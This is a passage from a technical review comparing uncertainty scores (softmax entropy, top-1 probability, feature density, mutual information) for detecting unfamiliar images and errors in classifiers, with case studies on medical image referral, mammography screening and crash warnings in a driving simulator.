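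A single network's entropy can be higher for an ambiguous familiar image than for an unfamiliar one. Suppose two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for an unfamiliar image, and both output (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous familiar one. The ensemble's predictive entropy is 1 bit for each image, but its mutual information is higher for the unfamiliar one. Each network has an entropy of 0.47 bits for the unfamiliar image and 1 bit for the ambiguous one, so a user with only one network would flag the ambiguous image instead of the unfamiliar one. In general, if two images have equal predictive entropy, the one with higher mutual information must have lower expected entropy, so at least one network in the ensemble gives it lower entropy than the other image.

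The proof covers only images with similar predictive entropy, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between an unfamiliar image and a clear, familiar one. Those comparisons matter most in benchmarks with few ambiguous images.

Later results support the claim that similar networks can differ on unfamiliar images. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports tests of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Across runs with the usual training loss, entropy's AUROC had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for detecting house numbers and 0.5 for detecting CIFAR-100 images. Some of these networks classified house numbers with high confidence.

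### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset with many ambiguous digits, to make the problem visible. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into images, to mix the codes of two different digits and produce an image somewhere between them. They drew several labels for each image from the averaged probabilities of an ensemble, and used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images. Dirty-MNIST combines these images with an equal number of ordinary MNIST digits, totaling 120,000 training and 20,000 test images.

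They then trained networks on Dirty-MNIST and used clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. For the clothing, entropy ranged from low to high, so it could not separate clothing from digits.

Half of Dirty-MNIST is ambiguous by design, so the test shows that entropy can fail in this way but not how often it does on ordinary datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues note that predictive entropy measures epistemic uncertainty well when the familiar images are known to have little aleatoric uncertainty. This is roughly true of carefully selected datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

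### Feature density

Their remedy takes the two estimates from different parts of one network. Softmax entropy still estimates aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they use the features z, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its logits. After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class and add up the densities:

q(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

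Here πₖ is the share of training images in class k, and N is the normal density with that class's mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. If the density of a new image's features is low, the image is probably unfamiliar and the user should ignore the softmax output. If the density is high, entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

This works only if familiar and unfamiliar images have different features. A network trained on horses, cows and zebras might compute nearly the same features for an okapi as for a horse, because its training never required it to tell them apart. Mukhoti and colleagues reduce the risk of this feature collapse with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch those differences.

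A ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalization was trained on Dirty-MNIST, which contains clear and ambiguous digits. The feature densities it gave to digits did not overlap with those it gave to images of clothing. The densities did overlap for LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections. Feature density could not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones, so the method still needs entropy for that.

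The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The CIFAR ensembles had five networks and the ImageNet ensemble had three.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Entropy, one network | Feature density, one network | Predictive entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 91.3% |
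| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 59.4% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

Feature density beat the entropy of a single network in every row and roughly matched the ensembles on small images, with a fraction of the computation. The ImageNet-O row makes entropy look weaker than it is. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) points out that ImageNet-O's creators chose images that were hard to detect using a ResNet-50's softmax. Mukhoti and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 here.

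Active-learning tests by Mukhoti and colleagues show more clearly that softmax entropy is a poor way to choose images for labelling when many are ambiguous. With clean digits to choose from, a classifier reached 90% accuracy after 160 labels using feature density and 245 using softmax entropy. An ensemble needed 155 with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy. When they offered 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels using feature density, but never got much above 50% using softmax entropy.

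### Why softmax works as well as it does

If a single softmax contained no information about unfamiliarity, its AUROC would be about 50%. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, observe that it usually scores between 75% and 99%, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They propose two mechanisms to explain this, both of which depend on how a network computes its logits. Apart from a small constant, the logit of class k is

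zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₖ

where z is the list of features, wₖ is the list of weights for class k, and θₖ is the angle between them.

One mechanism is the arrangement of the classes. Training tends to spread the final layer's weight vectors evenly, so with three classes they point about 120 degrees apart, and familiar images cluster along those directions. Unfamiliar images can fall in the large regions of low confidence between the clusters. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fixed the final layer's weights in a small digit classifier in several arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only evenly spaced weights and weights left free to train gave a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images of clothing.

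The other mechanism is filtering. A deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its classes and to ignore the rest. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, which makes ‖z‖ smaller, or has them in unusual combinations, which moves z away from every class direction. Pearce and colleagues combine the two mechanisms in a simplified formula for top-1 probability with K classes:

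p = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the angle to the nearest class direction. With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and cos θ = 0.9 give a top-1 probability of 0.9996. Halving the length lowers the probability to 0.95, and reducing cos θ to 0.5 as well lowers it further, to 0.70.

The filter was visible in a network trained on black-and-white digits of 9 × 9 pixels and run on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence contained noisy but recognisable traces of digits.

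Filtering can't work in the simple two-dimensional examples that critics of softmax often use, because there are no complex features to extract. There, moving a point further from the training data often just makes z longer, which raises confidence. Pearce and colleagues argue that these examples are a poor guide to photographs, where pixel brightness has a fixed maximum.

Filtering fails on photographs when an unfamiliar image has the features that the network has learned to detect. To measure this effect, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4% for entropy and 92.6% for a feature density similar to Mukhoti and colleagues'. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax layer, which can assign high confidence to features far from any training cluster and can't distinguish unfamiliar images from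 ambiguous ones. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to familiar and unfamiliar images having the same features. That figure is probably too high, because it also includes any error caused by flaws in their density estimate.

Unfamiliar images were much easier to detect with networks pretrained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on tasks such as classifying satellite images, pets or flowers, these networks had an average AUROC of 99.5% with entropy and 100.0% with feature density, although telling flowers from satellite images is an easy test.

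The two groups' results are compatible because Pearce and colleagues used standard datasets with few ambiguous images, while Mukhoti and colleagues deliberately added many. A single softmax contains some information about unfamiliarity, but ambiguous images can hide it. Feature density did better in both papers.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also object to feature-based scores. A classifier learns to tell its classes from each other, not from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a score based on distance between features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

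They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including recent designs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores computed from the logits, including top-1 probability and entropy, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. As with Dirty-MNIST, the logit-based scores separated these ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones poorly, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

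Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar images. With unlimited training data, the plausible models converge and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar images still exist. They showed this by approximating the plausible versions of a network's final layer. As the training set grew, the approximation became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a single network.

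This argument assumes that the training data eventually determine every part of the model. In Young's example of two sites, adding photographs from site A does not reduce the mutual information for a photograph from site B, however many are added. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger against practical approximations of epistemic uncertainty, such as one that varies only the final layer, than against epistemic uncertainty itself.

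### Entropy and top-1 probability on unseen classes

Galil and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of the two scores, benchmarking 525 ImageNet classifiers. They took unseen classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, after removing those that overlap with ImageNet's thousand classes. For each classifier, they sorted the unseen classes by its average confidence on 150 images per class. They then picked groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at eleven points in this order and tested the classifier on 50 other images per class.

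Level 0 contains the classes with the lowest confidence, which are the easiest to detect. At level 10, most classifiers did little better than guessing. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

For the median classifier, entropy detected unseen classes better than top-1 probability at every level except 7, 8 and 9.

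However, the two scores were not tested on the same classes. Galil and colleagues sorted the classes separately for each score, because classes chosen for their high top-1 probability would give any other score an unfair advantage. At most levels, a difference in results could therefore come from the classes as well as the score.

Entropy's leads at levels 0 and 10, the two extremes of difficulty, are more reliable than the results in between. If entropy does better on its own hardest classes than top-1 probability does on its own, entropy must also do better on the classes that are hardest for top-1 probability, because those are no harder for entropy than its own hardest classes. Similar reasoning applies to the easiest classes. Galil and colleagues use this argument to compare classifiers, and it works equally well for scores if average confidence is a good guide to difficulty.

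The table gives AUROCs from smaller tests that used the same unfamiliar images for both scores. Pearce and colleagues' results are averages over the other four datasets, and the *Generative Cross-Entropy* results come from models trained with the usual loss.

| Source | Training set | Unfamiliar images | Top-1 probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | MNIST | Four other datasets | 96.3% | 96.3% |
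| Pearce and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Four other datasets | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| Pearce and colleagues | House numbers | Four other datasets | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Pearce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Four other datasets | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| Pearce and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Four other datasets | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| *Generative Cross-Entropy* | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| *Generative Cross-Entropy* | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.2% | 88.4% |

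Entropy never did worse than top-1 probability, but its lead was usually less than a percentage point. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, which covers six training methods, entropy was ahead in all 12 comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.54 points. In nine of the 12, the gap was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, but both scores come from the same networks, so much of that variation should cancel out. Jaeger and colleagues' results on unseen classes also slightly favoured entropy for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

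### Why the shape of the distribution might help

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives a familiar image probabilities of 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog. It gives an unfamiliar image a probability of 0.65 for cat and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Top-1 probability ranks the unfamiliar image as safer, but entropy flags it because its entropy is 1.42 nats, compared with 0.67 for the familiar image.

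If both images were familiar and the probabilities were accurate, top-1 probability would rank them correctly, as Chow's rule implies. But how the remaining probability is divided may show that an image doesn't fit any class. This would help if ambiguous familiar images usually resemble two classes, while unfamiliar ones share a few features with many classes.

That explanation is conjecture, since none of these papers tested it. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 is consistent with it, because with 100 classes the remaining probability can be spread in many more ways. If the explanation is right, entropy should also have a smaller advantage on the hardest unseen classes. A viceroy closely resembles one known class, the monarch, so a network may give that class nearly all the probability. Entropy would then add little information to the top-1 probability. This fits the results at levels 7 to 9 but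 not at level 10, where entropy leads.

Pearce and colleagues' mechanisms don't explain the difference between the two scores, because their simplified formula divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes for every image. Entropy then depends only on top-1 probability, so both scores rank the images the same way. The scale of the logits could also contribute to the difference, as it does in error detection.

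Results for generalised entropy, which emphasises small probabilities, provide some indirect evidence. *VOLTA* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that generalised entropy detected unfamiliar images better than the best existing methods when Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023. But it was clearly worse than top-1 probability at detecting errors in Shin and Kim's tests. *VOLTA* also reports that many methods that beat top-1 probability on unfamiliar images become worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, however, found generalised entropy among the best scores for ordinary errors, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

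### What both scores leave out

Neither entropy nor top-1 probability changes when every logit rises or falls by the same amount, and this shared limitation may matter more than the difference between them. If unfamiliar images produce weaker features, as Pearce and colleagues found, the size of the logits may help detect them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) makes this argument for using the highest logit instead of top-1 probability. The energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), is another option because it also rises with the size of the logits.

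Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark includes both of these among its 22 scores. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far by how much they differ from the training images. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, the energy score and the highest logit were most often among the best on near datasets, and scores that use features replaced them as the distance increased. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores on middle and far datasets mostly measured how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Top-1 probability was among the most frequent winners only for detecting ordinary errors.

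The highest logit is not a safe default either. In Galil and colleagues' benchmark, it detected unfamiliar images less well than top-1 probability for most classifiers. But it improved detection by 10.6% for the vision transformer ViT-L/32-384, making that the best combination of classifier and score tested.

Because the best score varies so much, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict it from eight measurements of how a network's features and final weights are arranged, such as how tightly each class clusters. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and used it to choose a shortlist of scores for another. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed score. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and on fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

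Choosing a score by testing it on sample unfamiliar images is risky because the samples may not resemble the images the system later encounters. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of unseen classes. This improved detection of those classes but worsened detection of textures and of the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection.

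## Studies on medical images and driving

Passing doubtful cases to a person, such as a doctor or a driver, works only if most of the errors are in the cases with low confidence scores and there are few enough of those cases for people to check.

### Errors on six kinds of medical image

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine ways of finding a classifier's errors on images like those it was trained on. Three of their datasets, which cover colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal CT slices, have images of 28 × 28 pixels and 8 to 11 classes each. The others contain breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The nine methods included top-1 probability, dropout runs, ensembles of three networks, a score based on the Gini index, and several scores that use the network's internal features. They trained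 every network with dropout, even those that run only once per image, so that differences in training would not distort the comparison.

No method was consistently better at flagging errors than the top-1 probability of a single network, which agrees with Jaeger and colleagues' results on tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Ensembles classified more images correctly, for example 68.2% of kidney cells instead of 66.3%, but they were not consistently better at separating their errors from their correct predictions. AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but at a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct predictions, the scores still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. The ultrasound test set has only about 156 images, of which the single network misclassified about 40, so small differences there mean little.

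Bernhardt and colleagues tested the entropy of dropout runs only on the four datasets with more than two classes. For the X-rays and retinal photographs, they set the threshold for "diseased" so that 20% of healthy validation images would exceed it, rather than predicting the more likely of the two classes. If that threshold were a disease probability of 0.2, an image with a probability of 0.25 would count as diseased, although that answer would have a 75% chance of being wrong. Entropy is the same for 0.25 and 0.75, and so is the highest class probability, so neither can distinguish this image from one that is probably diseased.

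### Referring retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that is caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained a network to separate healthy from diseased eyes in photographs from a Kaggle competition. They used the mean of the disease probabilities across Monte Carlo dropout runs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

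When the network had to detect even mild disease, it was right on about 87% of the test photographs. Referring the most uncertain 20% to a doctor raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. At these rates, about 130 of every 1,000 predictions would be wrong, and the 200 referred photographs would include at least 50 of these errors. No doctor would check the remaining errors, which could number up to 80.

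Leibig and colleagues mainly reported AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. The table gives the AUC on the photographs that remained after referral.

| Photographs | Counted as diseased | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
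|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Level 1 or higher | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Level 2 or higher | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Level 1 or higher | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Level 2 or higher | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The entropy of the averaged probabilities worked about as well as the standard deviation, whose square is the epistemic part of the variance. Using top-1 probability from the same averages would have led to the same photographs being referred as using entropy, because there are only two classes.

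Many of the referred cases would also be hard for a doctor to diagnose. Some patients had one healthy eye and one diseased eye, so their overall diagnosis was unclear. At one threshold, their photographs made up nearly 20% of those referred and about 8% of the rest, although the network processed each eye separately.

With dropout switched off, entropy was a much worse guide. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of the photographs by entropy gave a lower AUC than referring the same number at random. Leibig and colleagues conclude that referral needs a Bayesian method, but later results on accuracy don't support so strong a conclusion.

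Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested twelve methods using predictive entropy as the score. They trained on American photographs and tested on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where clinics used different equipment. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the methods.

| Method | American, all | American, half referred | Indian, all | Indian, half referred | Indian, 70% referred |
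|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Dropout runs | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |

On the American photographs, the referred half contained 82% of the single network's errors and 86% of the errors made with dropout runs or the ensemble. Referral therefore caught errors nearly as well with a single network as with the other two methods.

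On the Indian photographs, the referred half contained only 55% of the errors for both the single network and dropout, and 70% for the ensemble. Random referral would catch 50%. But the ensemble's accuracy on the remaining photographs fell when referral rose from 50% to 70%, so its most confident predictions were wrong more often than its moderately confident ones. The usual test of diagnostic quality did not reveal this. On the same photographs, nearly all the methods met the British screening standard, which requires a system to recognise 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones.

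Band and colleagues describe the referral results on the Indian photographs as no better than random for most methods, because AUC fell for nine of the twelve when half the photographs were referred. Accuracy rose for all twelve. The two measures can disagree because each diseased eye counts heavily toward AUC when few remain. Suppose 1,000 healthy eyes and 20 diseased ones remain after referral, and the network gives 10 of the diseased eyes the same low probabilities as the healthy ones. Accuracy is 99%, but AUC is only about 0.75. This may also explain part of Leibig and colleagues' poor result for the network without dropout. A fall in AUC still matters to patients, since the disease in those 10 eyes would be missed.

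In another test, Band and colleagues left severe cases out of the training data and then tested the networks only on severe cases. Accuracy with dropout reached 100% once about half the photographs had been sent to a specialist. The single network had to send nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy. Entropy was therefore useful when the unfamiliar images showed more severe disease, but much less useful when they came from different clinics.

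### One score for a whole segmentation

When a network outlines a tumour or other structure, each pixel has a top-1 probability and an entropy. Referring single pixels to a specialist would save little work, because the specialist would still have to study the whole image to complete the outline. Borges and colleagues therefore look for a single score for deciding whether to refer the whole image. Unlike Christensen and colleagues, they do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

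Averaging the pixel scores is the obvious method, but most pixels are usually easy background. Suppose two images have 10,000 pixels each, and the network gives every pixel outside the predicted lesion a lesion probability of zero.

| Image | Size of predicted lesion | Lesion probability inside it | Average top-1 probability | Soft Dice Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 pixels | 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.95 |
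| B | 100 pixels | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Average top-1 probability and average entropy both wrongly rank B as safer, although the network's confidence is low for every pixel in B's lesion. Average top-1 probability would be the right score if users judged a segmentation by its share of correct pixels, but the Dice coefficient ignores correctly classified background.

The Soft Dice Confidence in the last column comes from the Dice formula itself. If yᵢ is 1 for pixels that truly belong to the lesion and ŷᵢ is 1 for pixels in the predicted lesion, the Dice coefficient is 2 Σᵢ yᵢŷᵢ / Σᵢ (yᵢ + ŷᵢ). The true labels are unknown when the system has to decide, so Borges and colleagues replace each one with its estimated probability pᵢ:

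Soft Dice Confidence = 2 Σᵢ pᵢŷᵢ / Σᵢ (pᵢ + ŷᵢ)

For image B this is 2 × 60 / (60 + 100) = 0.75.

The ideal score is the expected Dice coefficient, which averages over all 2ⁿ possible true outlines of an image with n pixels. Borges and colleagues checked the shortcut numerically, assuming that the pixels' labels are independent once the image is known. In the range they checked, its relative error was at most 0.172/s, where s is the sum of the probabilities inside the predicted lesion. For image A, s is 900, so the error is below 0.02%. This limit does not cover errors in the network's probabilities.

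They tested the score on six tasks, with one minus the Dice coefficient as the loss. The table gives AURC, with the value for a perfect ranking in the last column.

| Task | Average top-1 probability | Average entropy | Soft Dice Confidence | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| Breast cancer | 0.341 | 0.343 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Skin cancer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
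| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.282 | 0.262 |
| Optic cup (part of the eye) | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| Polyps | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.028 |

How pixel scores were combined affected AURC far more than which pixel score was used. Switching between entropy and top-1 probability changed AURC by at most 0.004, while using the Soft Dice Confidence to combine pixel scores lowered it by at least 0.028.

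The difference was also large on images from other sources. For three tasks, Borges and colleagues measured how many of the new images a system could accept while keeping the average Dice coefficient it had on familiar ones. With the Soft Dice Confidence, it could accept 64% for multiple sclerosis lesions, 22% for the optic cup and 61% for polyps. With either average, it could not reach that coefficient however few images it accepted. The 64% is only 16 of 25 scans, and finding the right threshold required the true outlines, which a hospital would not have for new patients.

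### From stored scans to patients

The retinopathy and segmentation studies were retrospective and simulated referral on stored images, so no patient's care depended on the result. A 2025 study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues did the same for breast screening in the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every mammogram. In the simulation, an AI model decided whether to recall a woman for more tests if it was confident, and two radiologists read the exam if it was not. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading* reports a dataset of 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found by screening and 34 that appeared between screenings. Radiologists' workload would have fallen by 38% with similar recall and detection rates, according to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing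 Accuracy* (2025).

The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. With only two outcomes, malignant or not, the entropy depends only on that probability. If the recall decision uses the same probability, the strategy amounts to two cut-offs, with the AI clearing exams below the lower one, recalling women above the higher one, and leaving the rest to radiologists. Top-1 probability would give the same strategy. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found in screening that the AI would have missed under this strategy.

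Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably won't carry over exactly to countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each exam. In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial that follows new patients while the system is in use.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a prospective study of a simpler strategy, in which a system excluded low-risk mammograms from human reading, so that radiologists read about a third of the exams. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. The system sorted exams by risk rather than by a separate uncertainty score, but the exams with the lowest risk are also those with the highest probability of being normal. This makes the study close to a test of top-1 probability applied only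 to exams predicted to be normal. It is the strongest evidence here that such a score can work in practice, but it compares whole screening strategies, so it can't show whether another score would do better.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that an uncertainty-aware system for mammograms had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of "normal" results that are correct) of 94.6%. In the Dutch data, fewer than 1% of exams had cancer, so calling every exam normal would have given a negative predictive value above 99%. Hall's lower figure suggests that the test set had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, and it doesn't show how much the uncertainty score helped.

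*A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* (2026) includes a prospective test on 366 images from patients and caregivers. The model's confidence was below 0.80 on only 24 of them, so a threshold at that level would have referred only those images. Clinicians changed their intended treatment in 101 cases after seeing the model's output, so confident errors could matter, but the paper warns against interpreting those changes as better outcomes for patients.

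*Real-Time AI-Based Assessment of Glottic Lesions During Flexible Laryngoscopy* compared an AI system's assessments of the vocal cords with those of experts. The system marked six of 109 cases as uncertain. In four others, it gave a definite answer that conflicted with the experts' majority view, calling two benign lesions malignant and missing two more. A doctor who checked only the uncertain cases would have caught none of those four.

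### Warning of crashes in a simulator

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested whether uncertainty rises before a self-driving car crashes. Their network steered a simulated car at about 15 miles per hour, using only the image from a front camera. It treated steering as classification, with 200 classes that each covered a quarter of a degree. They ran the network on each image 128 times with dropout and computed predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of runs that disagreed with the most common answer. They did not test top-1 probability.

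They labelled 200 images by hand, marking a steering angle as unsafe if about three seconds of travel in that direction would take the car off the road. Of the three scores, mutual information best separated unsafe angles from safe ones, with an AUROC of 77%. A second network predicted the angle as a number, and the variance of its predictions had an AUROC of only 64%.

Mutual information was also the most promising predictor of crashes. It worked best three seconds ahead, when a threshold flagged 73% of the moments that led to a crash and 28% of those that led to normal driving. With false alarms this frequent, a driver would probably learn to ignore the warnings. The figures may also be optimistic, because Michelmore and colleagues chose the threshold on the same recordings they used to measure its performance.

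The advantage of mutual information may come partly from how the network divided up the steering angles. If every dropout run gives 5° and 5.25° a probability of 0.5 each, predictive entropy is 0.69 nats, although either angle would keep the car on the road. Mutual information is zero because the runs all give the same probabilities. Michelmore and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A later paper, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), presents a framework for attaching statistical guarantees to uncertainty estimates for this kind of controller. Such guarantees can limit the error in estimating a network's uncertainty, but only measurements on real roads can show whether high uncertainty predicts crashes there.
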